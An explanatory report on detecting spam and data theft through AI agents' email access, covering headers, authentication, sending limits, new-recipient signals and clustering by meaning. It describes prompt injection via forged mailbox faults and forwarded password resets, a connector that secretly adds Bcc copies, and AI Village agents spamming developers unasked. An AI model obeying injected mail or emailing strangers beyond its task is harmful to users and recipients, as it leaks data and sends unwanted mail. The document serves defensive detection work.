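# Detecting data theft and spam sent through AI agents' email access

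## How does an AI agent send email, and how is that access misused?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user or for an operator, the person or company that runs the agent. Many agents now have permission to read and send email from a mailbox, so they can answer routine mail, chase invoices or arrange meetings without a person approving each message. The same permission can also be used for data theft, which is sending private data to someone not entitled to it (exfiltration), and for spam, which is unsolicited mail to many people, fraudulent or not. Detection relies on the records that a message leaves between the user's request and the recipient's inbox.

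### The path of one message

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides an email agent into a language model, a framework and an email service. The model interprets the user's request but has no direct access to the mailbox, so it produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function. The framework runs the call and returns the result to the model, which may then choose a further step. If a user tells the agent to send last month's invoice to a customer, the model would probably produce one call to search for the invoice and another to send it. In an example from AgentMail, a company that sells mailboxes for agents, the sending call has four fields: the inbox to send from, a list of recipients, a subject and the text.

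The user's request is only part of what determines that choice. Wu and colleagues write the agent's decision context at step t as

C_t = ⟨P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω⟩

where P_sys is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), I_u is the user's current instruction, M_t is the mailbox content available to the model at that step, and Ω is the set of tools. From this context the model infers what is going on in the mailbox, then picks an email operation or declines to act. Anyone who knows the address can add to M_t simply by sending a message. Incoming mail is therefore untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that its user or operator did not write.

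After the framework passes the message on, the message commonly goes to a submission server, which accepts mail from account holders, and then travels to the recipient's server, directly or through relays, by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a draft revision of the standard, requires a server that reports success at the end of the message data to either deliver the message or report the failure. The steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets email standards, has approved the revision, according to the IETF's *Protocol Action*. The process is the same whether a person or a model wrote the text. SMTP has no command for recalling a delivered message, so a detector that works after delivery can stop only later messages.

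### A person's mailbox or the agent's own

Some people connect an agent to the email account they already use. *Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026) describes agents that read all of a person's mail, decide what to ignore, draft some replies for approval and send others on their own. Other agents have a separate address. Nylas, which sells email and calendar interfaces to software developers, offers agent accounts with their own mailbox and calendar, and claims that outsiders cannot distinguish them from accounts that people run. Nous Research's *AgentMail Skill*, a set of instructions for an agent, limits use of the AgentMail service to inboxes the agent owns and excludes a user's existing mailbox.

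The choice affects what an analyst can compare new activity against. A person's account may hold years of correspondence, which makes a good baseline (the record of an account's normal sending), but the agent's messages are mixed in with the person's own. The headers, the lines at the top of a message that name its sender and recipients, may not separate the two. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008) distinguishes the From field, which names the author, from the Sender field, which names the mailbox that transmitted the message, as when a secretary sends a letter for someone else. When an agent sends from the user's own account, the author's mailbox is also the transmitting mailbox, and the standard advises leaving the Sender field out, so no standard field shows the recipient that an agent sent the message.

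An agent-owned address avoids this mixing, but a new one has no history. It may also hold little worth stealing at first. Bulk sending is the more obvious risk, because software can create these mailboxes on demand. AgentMail advertises programmatic inbox creation and "No restrictive rate/sending limits" on its launch page at Y Combinator, the start-up investor. The page is marketing and also lists permissions and guardrails, so it is weak evidence of how the company polices abuse. A sending limit on each mailbox does not stop an operator who can open another one.

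### Visible recipients and actual recipients

A sender can name recipients in three fields. To holds the primary recipients, and Cc ("carbon copy") holds others who should get a copy. Bcc ("blind carbon copy") holds recipients whose addresses the others should not see. Resnick describes three ways mail programs handle Bcc. A program may delete the Bcc line from every copy before sending. It may delete the line from the copies for To and Cc recipients but leave it in a separate copy for the blind recipients. Or it may send an empty Bcc line, which reveals that blind copies exist but not who received them.

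Deleting the line does not stop delivery, because mail servers use the addresses in a message's envelope, not those in its headers. Klensin's text separates the envelope, which carries a return address and the list of delivery addresses, from the content, which includes the headers. In an example from MailPace, an email delivery company, the envelope lists Bob, Carol and Ted, but the headers show only Bob under To and Carol under Cc. Ted also gets the message, and neither Bob nor Carol can tell.

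The recipient list in a delivered message may be incomplete, so anyone investigating a theft needs the server's list. A mismatch between the two is not suspicious by itself. In a proposal for a header that would record the delivery address, Crocker points out that this address may differ from every address in the visible headers. Mailing lists are a common reason, according to the SMTP standard as quoted in a discussion under the IETF's *Ticket #15* (2021). Some legitimate messages have no visible recipients because users occasionally leave out every recipient field, as Bernstein notes in *Internet mail message header format*.

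Whoever writes an incoming message can use the Reply-To field to suggest where replies should go, and a reply-all normally copies the addresses from the original To and Cc lines. An outsider can therefore supply the destination of an agent's reply without giving the agent any instructions.

A message's envelope can list several recipients. When they share a destination server, Klensin encourages sending one copy for all of them. One transmission may therefore reach fifty people, but a monitor that counts messages instead of recipients will count it only once.

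### What sender authentication proves

Receiving servers run three checks on where a message came from. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a list of servers that may send for it, and the receiving server checks the connecting server against that list. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending side attaches a cryptographic signature that names a domain. Neither check requires its domain to match the one in the From address that a reader sees. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) adds that requirement, so a message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the From address. Strict matching requires the two domains to be identical, while relaxed matching also accepts domains that belong to the same organisation, such as mail.example.com and example.com.

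According to the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain for that message, but not that the message is safe or wanted. The checks authenticate domains, not individual people or programs, and content analysis is outside the standard's scope.

Mail from a misused agent, such as a message carrying a stolen customer list, normally passes sender authentication checks. The agent sends it through the account's usual service, from a server that the domain owner has approved, with a valid signature. A failed check does not prove abuse, because some authorised messages also fail. A pass does let the receiving organisation attribute a stream of mail to a domain with some confidence, and so count a run of spam against that domain's reputation.

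### Routes to misuse

In the simplest case, the operator wants the agent to send spam or steal data. The harmful purpose is then in the system prompt or the user's instruction, and the agent does what it was told, so comparing the message with the request will not reveal the misuse. The operator may also control the agent's logs, in which case only the mail services and the recipients can provide independent evidence.

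Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. It doesn't require the operator's cooperation. Fowler applies Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" to agents with direct mailbox access, because they combine untrusted content, sensitive information and a way to communicate with outsiders. In Willison's example, which Fowler reproduces, a stranger uses no technical trick and simply writes to the assistant, falsely claiming that its user said to forward his password-reset emails to a new address and then delete them from the inbox.

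How often agents fall for such messages depends heavily on the attack. When Wu and colleagues used standard templates, which order the agent to drop its task and do something else, only 4.58% to 8.13% of attempts succeeded. Such orders conflict with the system prompt and the user's request, and their harmful aim is explicit. The researchers then forged signs of a mailbox fault so that the harmful operation looked like a repair, and this succeeded in 353 of 480 controlled trials (73.54%). They also report hijacking all 63 email applications they tested, with fewer than two attempts on average before the first success. The researchers were testing an attack they had designed themselves, though 22 of the 67 vendors they contacted formally acknowledged the risk. In a prototype, making the agent verify the claimed mailbox state blocked the attack effectively, but the researchers found no existing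 application that did this.

The forged fault matters as much for detection as the success rate, because an agent misled by it may record the theft as routine maintenance. The agent's explanation of why it sent a message is therefore weak evidence.

Fowler describes one person who, as a precaution, gives an agent read-only access to mail and no internet connection. The agent writes its proposed replies to a plain text file for a human to review. This removes outside communication from the trifecta, but also removes most of the convenience. Fowler had heard of no major breach through agentic email by February 2026, but this is one practitioner's impression, not a count of incidents.

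A hijacked account is a different problem because the attacker holds a password, a login session or the key that a program uses to reach the mail service. The attacker can instruct the agent, or bypass it and send mail directly, in which case the agent's software has no tool call to record. Wu and colleagues exclude stolen credentials from their study and assume the attacker can only send mail to the victim. But prompt injection can lead to hijacking. Many services reset passwords by email, so an agent that forwards one reset message may give the attacker control of another account.

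With a tampered tool, the user's request and the model's tool call can both be harmless, but the function that runs the call does something extra. The postmark-mcp connector, for example, secretly added a blind copy to outgoing mail. A log that records nothing after the tool call won't show the added copy.

An agent can send unwanted mail even without an attacker or a malicious operator. If its goal is harmless, such as raising money for charity or publicising a project, it may still decide to email strangers, as agents did in the AI Village, a public experiment with open-ended tasks. In such cases there is no malicious instruction for a detector to find.

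### What each harm leaves behind, and who can see it

Spam goes to many recipients, so it tends to produce a rise in sending, many addresses new to the account, and complaints from people who did not want the mail. Data theft may take only one message to one address, which barely changes the volume, and the recipient has every reason not to report it. A sending limit that would stop most bulk mail will therefore let through a single email with a stolen contract attached. Neither pattern is guaranteed, since a spammer can spread a campaign over many accounts so that each sends only a little, and a thief can send a database in pieces.

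An investigator can look for these traces in three places. The first is the agent's software, which can log the user's request, the content the model read and the exact tool call. It is the only place where an investigator can directly compare what the user asked for with what the agent tried to do. Its logs don't include mail that a hijacker sends without using the agent, and they may not show what a tampered tool did after the call.

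The sending mail service has each message's sender and recipient addresses, including Bcc recipients, and the account's sending history. It also has the message text unless the sender encrypted it. It can therefore detect an unfamiliar address or a sudden burst of messages, but it normally has no record of why a message was sent. A first email to an outside accountant looks much the same whether the user requested it or an injected instruction prompted it.

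The receiving mail provider has the message, the authentication results and the reactions of its own users, and a large provider can compare similar messages from many senders. It has no access to what the agent's user requested, and it cannot count recipients at other providers. It is well placed to catch spam but poorly placed to detect theft, because the receiving mailbox usually belongs to the thief.

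### How to measure a detector

A detector at any of these points will miss some harmful messages and flag some harmless ones. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful messages | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless messages | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of harmful messages that the detector flags, is 80% (16 of 20). The false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that it flags, is 1% (100 of 10,000). Precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is about 14% (16 of 116). Even with a false positive rate of only 1%, a reviewer checking these alerts would open roughly six harmless messages for every harmful one.

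Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are. With 200 harmful messages instead of 20, and the same recall and false positive rate, the detector would flag 160 harmful and 100 harmless messages, raising precision to about 62%. Precision measured on a test set that is half attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in a working mailbox, where attacks are rare.

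## Can sending volume and recipients' reactions reveal spam?

A mail service can count an agent's messages and recipients before the mail leaves, without reading the text. Recipients' reactions are better evidence that people did not want the mail, but they come only after delivery. For an agent that writes to a few dozen strangers a day, the most useful early signal is how many recipients are new to the account, because the total volume can stay far below every published limit.

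### Counts available before the mail leaves

The simplest signal is the number of messages per hour and per day. The number of distinct recipients is a better measure of reach, since one message can have many. Google's sending limits for Gmail accounts in Workspace, its service for organisations, count five messages to the same ten addresses as 50 total recipients but only 10 unique ones. Distribution lists can hide some of this reach. NCU, a university that uses Microsoft 365, tells its users that a list from its address book counts as one recipient, while a personal contact group counts each person separately.

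The new-recipient share is the fraction of recipients in a period to whom the account has never written before. If R is the set of today's distinct recipients and H is the set of addresses in the account's sending history, the share is

|R \ H| / |R|

where R \ H means the recipients in R who are not in H. Two adjustments make it more useful against spam. A support agent that answers first-time enquiries will have a share near 100% even though every recipient wrote first, so the detector should treat people who have already written to the account as known. It should also wait for a reply, or for some weeks without a complaint, before it adds a stranger to H. Otherwise a second mailing to the same strangers would score zero.

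Regular timing is the weakest of these signals. Software that sends on a schedule leaves nearly equal gaps between messages, but invoice reminders and weekly newsletters are sent this way too. A spammer can also add random delays.

### Reactions that come after sending

A bounce is a notice that an email could not be delivered. A hard bounce means the failure is permanent, most often because the address does not exist. A large number of hard bounces suggests that the sender guessed or bought the addresses. Most bounces come back while the two mail servers are still connected, though some take hours or days, according to guidance for bulk senders from the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG, 2026), an industry body whose members include large senders and mailbox providers. A monitor can therefore use bounces to stop the rest of a spam run, but not its first messages.

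Replies take longer to arrive and are harder to interpret. A low reply rate doesn't distinguish spam from receipts or meeting notes, which people rarely answer either. The content of replies is more informative than their number, since a reply of "stop" clearly shows that the recipient doesn't want the emails.

The complaint rate is the share of delivered messages that recipients report as spam, usually with a button in their mail program. Some mailbox providers send these reports to the sending service through a feedback loop. Amazon Simple Email Service (SES), a bulk-sending service, calculates the rate only from mail to domains that return such reports. AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs* warn that for every person who complains, there may be dozens who disliked the mail but did not or could not complain.

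Some anti-spam organisations and mailbox providers also run spamtraps, which are addresses kept only to catch senders with bad mailing practices. Some are created for this purpose, and others were once valid but have long been unused. Mail to a spamtrap therefore suggests that the sender guessed or bought addresses, or kept an outdated list, and AWS treats even a small number of these messages as serious. The reports are slow, though, and AWS may need three weeks or more to tell whether a sender has fixed the problem.

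### What the published limits stop

Gmail, Amazon SES and Exchange Online (Microsoft's hosted mail service) publish limits on how much an account can send. Amazon SES also publishes the bounce and complaint rates at which it will act.

Google's daily limits apply over a rolling 24 hours and count mail sent from an account's aliases and by people with delegated access. For Exchange Online, the figures below come from universities that use it. The University of Pittsburgh's *Understanding Microsoft Exchange Online Limits* gives 10,000 recipients a day and 30 messages a minute, and UT Health San Antonio explains what happens to a mailbox that exceeds its limits. Microsoft itself describes another limit, on external recipients across a whole tenant, meaning all of one customer organisation's accounts. A Microsoft notice reproduced in PUPUWEB's *Resuming rollout of Exchange Online tenant outbound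 email limits* (2026) scheduled enforcement for larger tenants between March and April 2026.

| Service | Threshold | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, paid Workspace account | 2,000 messages a day; 3,000 unique recipients, of whom 2,000 may be external | No new messages for up to 24 hours |
| Gmail, trial Workspace account | 500 messages a day; 500 unique external recipients | No new messages for up to 24 hours |
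| Exchange Online mailbox | 10,000 recipients in 24 hours | No sending until the 24-hour count falls below the limit |
| Exchange Online mailbox | 30 messages a minute | The server rejects the excess from mail programs that submit by SMTP, which must retry |
| Exchange Online tenant | External recipients per day: 5,000 for trials, otherwise set by number of licences | The sender gets a non-delivery report |
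| Amazon SES, bounce rate | 5%, then 10% | Account review, then a possible pause in sending |
| Amazon SES, complaint rate | 0.1%, then 0.5% | Account review, then a possible pause in sending |

Microsoft also filters outgoing mail by content. According to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Outbound spam protection in EOP*, the service scans every outbound message and sends suspected spam from a separate group of servers with a worse reputation, whose mail many receiving organisations refuse. It also alerts administrators when an account exceeds a limit or sends in a suspicious pattern. Microsoft reasons in *Configure outbound spam filtering policies* that outbound spam from a user typically means someone has compromised the account. That assumption fits a hijacked mailbox better than an agent carrying out its operator's instructions.

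Administrators can set tighter limits. securitydocs' *Anti spam outbound*, a set of third-party notes, lists Microsoft's standard recommendation as 500 external recipients an hour and 1,000 recipients a day, after which the system bars the user from sending. Even these limits are generous for an agent that handles one person's correspondence. They were designed to deter large mailings. When Microsoft (2012) raised the daily cap from 1,500 recipients to 10,000, it described such caps as a way to discourage high volumes of unsolicited commercial mail.

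Whether a sender crosses Amazon's thresholds depends more on the quality of its mailing list than on the list's size. In the bounce rate, SES counts only hard bounces from domains the sender has not verified as its own. It calculates the bounce and complaint rates over a "representative volume" of mail, an amount typical of that sender, instead of a fixed number of days. AWS may also investigate manually when it detects an unusual change in an account's sending pattern, but it publishes no threshold for such changes.

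### The AI Village emails of December 2025

AI Digest runs AI Village, where AI agents have computers and a group chat. On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, and to get confirmation that each act was appreciated. Several agents chose to email their thanks to software developers and educators, though nobody had told them to send email.

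The fullest account of the week is AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary written by the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. It reports hundreds of unsolicited emails in total. On the first day Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. On the second day Haiku sent 31, Opus 12 and Sonnet 14. The summary also gives running totals of 118 "verified acts" by the end of 24 December and 157 on Christmas Day, but it is unclear whether these cover Haiku alone or the whole group.

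In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed part of Christmas Day from the project's published logs, which are better evidence than the summary. Opus found the address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code contributions. It emailed Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, Guido van Rossum at 10:28 and Pike at 10:43. After emailing Pike, the agent checked that its Sent folder count had risen from 58 to 59.

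Pike complained angrily in public. According to the AI-written summary, the developer Dan Abramov wrote to the agents that spamming people was not a kindness, and van Rossum replied "Stop." The summary mentions one warm reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business. On 26 December, the organisers banned unsolicited email and the agents stopped their campaigns. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison that the team had added the new rule to the agents' prompt and probably should have done so sooner.

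No published volume limit would have caught these emails. Each agent had a Google Workspace account, and Haiku's 24 messages were 1.2% of the 2,000 that a paid account may send in a day. If all ten agents had matched Haiku's 31 messages on the second day, their combined 310 would still have been within one account's limit. Opus's three emails in 29 minutes were also far below Microsoft's limit of 30 a minute. They were 14 and 15 minutes apart, but two gaps are too few to establish a regular pattern.

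A comparison with each agent's own history would have worked better, at least at first. M3AAWG suggests that sending companies can flag a customer whose volume rises more than 40% above its usual level. The agents had spent the previous week on a chess tournament, so Haiku's 24 emails in a day probably exceeded its usual level by much more than 40%. But a detector that compared each day with the one before would not have flagged either agent on the second day, when Haiku's count rose by 29% and Opus's by 9%.

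An alert based on the share of new recipients would probably have fired first, within a few messages, and that share would have stayed high as the agents emailed more strangers. This is an inference from the counts, since there is no record of anyone running such a detector on the accounts.

Bounces become less useful once an agent learns to find real addresses, as in December, when the .patch method found addresses that developers had used. They would have been more useful in an earlier AI Village episode that Willison describes, in which four agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses. If most of those messages bounced, the bounce rate was above 50%, and Amazon SES may pause an account at 10%.

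Complaints ended the campaign, but only after the agents had been sending for days. The complaints reached the project as emails and a public post. Two complaints among 400 messages would be 0.5%, a rate at which Amazon SES may pause sending, but its published complaint rate includes only reports that come through feedback loops. Monitoring only that rate could have missed the two emails, which a monitor that checked replies for objections would have caught.

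### A small rise in volume, a large rise in strangers

Suppose an agent normally sends 40 messages a day, each to one person, and 10% of the recipients are new. Today it sends 60, and 95% of the recipients are new.

| | Normal day | Today | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Messages | 40 | 60 | up by half |
| New recipients | 4 | 57 | about 14 times as many |
| Known recipients | 36 | 3 | down by 92% |

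Today's number of new recipients is much further from normal than today's volume. If daily volume followed a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 40, its standard deviation would be √40, or about 6.3 messages. Today's 60 messages would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is unusual but could be a busy day. If each recipient had an independent 10% chance of being new, 60 messages would bring 6 new recipients on average, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.3. Today's 57 new recipients would be about 22 standard deviations above that average.

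In real mail, unlike in this model, new contacts tend to come in batches, for example when the user starts a project or organises an event, so the figure of 22 overstates the evidence. A threshold based on the account's own busiest days for new contacts would be more realistic.

The share of new recipients also gives an earlier warning. M3AAWG's 40% rule would trigger at the 57th message, when about 53 strangers would already have mail. A detector that updates the share after each message could hold the queue once nine of the first ten recipients are new. Under the same simple model, the chance of nine or more new recipients in the first ten on a normal day is about one in 100 million. Batches of new contacts may make false alarms far more common, but a reviewer can check ten messages quickly, and most of those strangers would receive nothing.

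A detector should use the number of new recipients as well as their share. An operator could hide messages to 57 strangers among 513 messages to addresses it controls, which would bring the share back down to 10% but leave the count at 57. Unlike these two measures, the recipient likelihood score depends on which recipients normally appear together, because it compares a message's set of recipients with earlier sets. It is more useful against data theft.

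### Consent, and the harmless mail that looks the same

Whether an alert is a false positive depends on what counts as spam, and anti-abuse organizations define spam mainly by consent. Spamhaus, which maintains blocklists that mail providers use, defines it as mail that is both unsolicited and bulk. Mail is unsolicited if the recipient gave no verifiable permission, and bulk if it belongs to a larger batch with substantively identical content. A single message to a stranger is therefore not automatically spam, but the same approach can become spam when a sender automates it and repeats it at scale.

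M3AAWG's 2026 guidance requires explicit consent before bulk or marketing mail and recommends confirmed opt-in, where a person must click a link or reply before receiving any more mail. It calls cold email, an unsolicited attempt to start a business relationship, abusive. M3AAWG's separate position on cold email targets deceptive mail that imitates one-to-one correspondence, according to its summary.

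Neither M3AAWG nor Spamhaus makes an exception for mail that an AI agent sends. M3AAWG's 2026 guidance has no rules specific to AI agents, so its ordinary consent requirement applies. Spamhaus discusses cold-email senders who use language models to reword one basic message many times, and it still treats the result as spam. A detector therefore has to group these messages by meaning instead of wording.

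It is uncertain whether the AI Village emails meet these definitions of spam. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, an industry commentary, calls them textbook spam under Spamhaus's definition. They were unsolicited, but the email to Pike discussed his own work in detail, so it is debatable whether the batch had substantively identical content. The commentary accepts that M3AAWG's definition fits less clearly, since the emails had no obvious commercial purpose. It also claims that the agents simulated engagement by checking their own Sent folders, but those checks didn't fake any response from a recipient.

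The new-recipient share is hardest to interpret for legitimate sales outreach. Spam Resource's *New M3AAWG publication* (2025) points out that every business relationship has a first message. A sales agent's normal share may already be 90%, so a rise to 95% would mean little. Bounces, complaints and a daily limit on how many strangers the agent may contact are more useful here. Spamhaus would classify many mass-outreach campaigns as spam even though their senders consider them legitimate, so an operator has to decide what it counts as spam before it can measure false positives.

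Newsletters show the opposite pattern, with high volume and regular timing but a low share of new recipients, because most have received earlier issues. That share jumps with the first issue or when the sender imports a list. M3AAWG recommends validating the added addresses after an unusual jump in list growth, and keeping records of where and when each person signed up. A detector with access to those records could check consent before the mail is sent and distinguish a welcome first issue from a mailing to a bought list, which it couldn't do from sending counts alone.

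A newly deployed agent with its own address has no history, so the share of its recipients who are new is 100% on its first day. If the agent is taking over existing correspondence, its operator can supply the user's past contacts as a baseline. Otherwise, a low initial sending limit is safer than an anomaly score. M3AAWG similarly suggests that senders using new domains raise volume gradually, over about six weeks on average, while watching bounces and complaints, because mailbox providers are suspicious of domains with no record.

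A spammer can also fake an account's history. Spamhaus reports that some cold-email operations use tools that warm up accounts and interact with their own messages to simulate engagement. A high reply rate is therefore weak evidence that recipients want the mail, unless the replies come from people with no connection to the sender.

### Counting across accounts

All of these signals weaken when an operator spreads its mail over many accounts. Suppose it opens 100 mailboxes and sends 20 messages from each. The group sends 2,000 messages without any single mailbox looking busy. If recipients complain about 0.5% of the messages, the group would draw about ten complaints, but each mailbox would have only about a 10% chance of drawing any.

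Sending few messages doesn't reliably protect a spammer, because one complaint among 20 messages is a complaint rate of 5%. Spam Resource notes that senders who keep volumes low and rotate domains can still reach high rates with only a few complaints, and their mail ends up in spam folders. But a single complaint is weak evidence, since the recipient may have reported the message by mistake. Pooling the counts makes the rate more stable and easier to notice.

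The best way to group accounts is by operator, the customer that pays for or controls them. Microsoft's tenant limit, for example, applies to the external recipients of a whole organisation. Each extra licence raises the limit by less than the one before, and a trial tenant cannot exceed 5,000 external recipients a day however many licences it has.

However, operators can use false identities. MailChannels' *Cloudflare and Stripe have an abuse problem* argues that a cap on one billing relationship does not stop an attacker who has stolen cards or runs many small agents in parallel. That argument is about a spending cap, but a cap on messages per customer has the same weakness.

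Mailboxes can also be grouped by credential, such as the key that software uses to reach the mail service. One key that controls 100 mailboxes links them even if each has a different display name and domain. The mail service and the agent platform can see this link, but the receiving provider normally can't. A shared key is good evidence that mailboxes are connected, but separate keys aren't evidence that they're independent, because an operator can issue a different key for each mailbox.

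A third way to group messages is by the domains they link to, and the receiving provider can do this too. Spam usually has to direct recipients to a website, so 100 unrelated senders that link to the same little-known site may belong to one campaign. M3AAWG notes that mailbox providers may judge a sender's reputation by any domain in a message, including those in its links. It also warns that customers of a sending company may share a click-tracking domain, so one bad sender can damage the others' reputations. A detector should therefore ignore shared tracking services and popular websites, or give them little weight. Spamhaus has also seen cold-email senders use large sets of throwaway domains, which splits a campaign across many groups here too.

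Pooling works only across accounts the monitor can see. Willison observed that the AI Village agents had open access to a computer, so without an instruction not to email people, nothing would have stopped them from registering for free webmail elsewhere. If they had switched, counts from their Workspace accounts would have shown a drop in sending while the campaign continued from another provider. To detect this, the agent's own software would need to record browser activity as well as use of the official email tool.

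## What gives spam away when every message is worded differently?

To pool counts across accounts, a monitor has to recognize that messages from different senders belong to one campaign. Filters have traditionally looked for copied text, but a spammer can now have a language model write a new message for every recipient. The spammer still wants something from the recipients, though, so the link, the reply address and the request usually vary less than the wording.

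### Matching copied text

The simplest method uses a hash, a short value that a program computes from a text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so a mail service can recognise a known spam message without keeping the message. But with an ordinary hash, changing one character produces an unrelated value, so a spammer can defeat this method by inserting each recipient's name.

Near-duplicate detection tolerates small changes. The filter splits a message into overlapping word sequences, so "please read the attached report" becomes "please read the", "read the attached" and "the attached report". If A and B are the sets of sequences in two messages, their similarity is

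J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of sequences the messages share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. It runs from 0 to 1. A service with millions of messages can't compare every pair in full, so it applies a hash function to all the sequences in a message and keeps only the smallest value. With a random hash function, the chance that two messages have the same smallest value equals J. Repeating this with a hundred functions gives a good estimate of J from a hundred stored numbers.

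Take two invented emails from a company that sells online shops:

> Hi Priya, I saw your bakery has no online ordering page. We build them for small shops in a week. See examples at brightcart.example and book a call before Friday.

> Dear Tom, customers who look for a florist at night often want to order straight away. Our team can add a checkout to your site within days. Samples are on brightcart.example; could we talk this week?

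The first email has 28 three-word sequences and the second has 34. They have none in common, so their similarity is 0. If the sender had instead reused the first email for Tom, changing only the name and the word "bakery", the two emails would share 23 of their 28 sequences, for a similarity of 23/33, or about 0.70. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would catch that lightly edited copy but miss the rewrite, and lowering the threshold wouldn't help. Comparing single words doesn't help much either, because the two emails share only seven: the domain and six everyday words such as "your" and "week".

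### What tends to stay constant

Broken into parts, the two emails look much more alike.

| | Email to Priya | Email to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | No online ordering page | Customers want to order at night |
| Offer | A page within a week | A checkout within days |
| Evidence | Examples on brightcart.example | Samples on brightcart.example |
| Request | Book a call before Friday | Talk this week |

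The link is usually the most useful clue, provided the filter looks beyond the exact web address. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports data from Cofense, which sells phishing defence. In 2025, 76% of the web addresses that began an infection appeared only once across Cofense's customers, but 94% of those addresses reused infrastructure the company had seen before. A blocklist of full addresses would therefore have missed most of them the first time, while a list of the systems behind them could have caught many. These figures come from one vendor and cover only phishing, the type of spam that uses fraud to obtain passwords, money or access.

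Some messages have no link. Cofense classed 18% of the malicious emails it identified in 2025 as conversational, meaning they relied on a reply or a routine business action. The reply address can connect such messages, since the sender has to receive the answers somewhere. If a hundred apparently unrelated senders direct replies to one mailbox, that is a strong clue, but a spammer with many mailboxes can use a different one for each recipient.

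The requested action is harder to vary without giving up the purpose of the campaign, but it is also less distinctive, because thousands of honest companies ask strangers to book a call. The sequence of claims is less distinctive too, since ordinary sales pitches also present a problem, a quick remedy, some examples and a deadline. A shared request or sequence is therefore best used as supporting evidence when a link or reply address already connects the messages.

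### AkiraBot's messages to websites

*AkiraBot* (2025), a report by the security company SentinelOne, documents individually written spam on a large scale, though it was sent through website contact forms and chat boxes, not email. SentinelOne obtained the bot's files and logs. The bot gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini a template and text copied from the target's website. The model returned a marketing message that briefly described the site, and the bot submitted it to promote a dubious search-ranking service.

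The bot's own logs listed more than 420,000 distinct domains as targets and at least 80,000 as successfully spammed. The archives from January 2025 recorded only about 11,000 failures. These records track submissions, so they don't show how many site owners read the messages. The bot also got past CAPTCHAs (tests meant to block automated visitors) and hid its location behind proxy servers, so its success can't be credited to the wording alone. SentinelOne claims only that unique text "likely" helped the messages get past spam filters.

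The operator also rotated the domains in the messages, yet SentinelOne still considered those domains the easiest thing to block. It published 34 of them, and 29 contain a variant of the brand name Akira or ServiceWrap. A filter for similar names could have connected most of the campaign but would have missed names like "letsgetcustomers".

Every version of AkiraBot used the same proxy credentials and one of two OpenAI keys. SentinelOne used these to link the versions, but the websites receiving the spam could not see them. OpenAI could see its own keys, and it disabled the one involved after SentinelOne shared its research. AkiraBot's success rate is a poor guide to how well similar messages would do by email, because mail providers have evidence that websites don't get from a contact form, including authenticated sending domains and account histories.

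### Grouping by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A model assigns similar lists to texts with similar meanings, even when the words differ. The usual way to compare two embeddings, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score near 1 means the lists point in almost the same direction. A detector can compute this score for pairs of messages and group those that score above a threshold. The emails to Priya and Tom share no three-word phrase, but they should score high because both offer online ordering to a small shop.

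Looking for messages with similar meanings also causes false positives. An estate agency receives many genuine enquiries that mean nearly the same thing, and a support agent sends many genuine answers to the same question. A cluster of similar messages is more suspicious if the senders claim to be unrelated but link to the same destination, or if one agent sent all the messages to strangers. The agent's own software is well suited to detecting the second pattern because it can compare every message the agent has written without data from other accounts.

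Few studies directly measure how well emails can be grouped by campaign, but some evidence suggests that representations of meaning carry over to AI-written mail. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier detector that used several language models to turn emails into vectors, lists of numbers like embeddings. Its developers trained it only on conventional phishing and harmless mail. On a set with 333 AI-written phishing emails, each aimed at a particular person, it reached an F1 score of 91%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. However, the detector classified single messages as phishing or harmless and did not have to identify which ones came from the same campaign.

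### Classifying what a message asks for

A language model can also classify a message by its purpose, such as "asks for a password" or "offers a service to a stranger". Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails*, sorted phishing by type of intent and concluded that existing models could detect and categorise it. A category is more useful to an analyst than a yes-or-no verdict, because a request for a payment and a request for a password call for different responses.

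*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, detected phishing in a set of 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives, so its roughly ten errors were all missed phishing emails. The test was too small to show that false positives would be rare in practice. Even if all 381 emails had been harmless, zero false positives would be statistically compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.8%, or up to 80 false alarms in a mailbox with 10,000 harmless messages.

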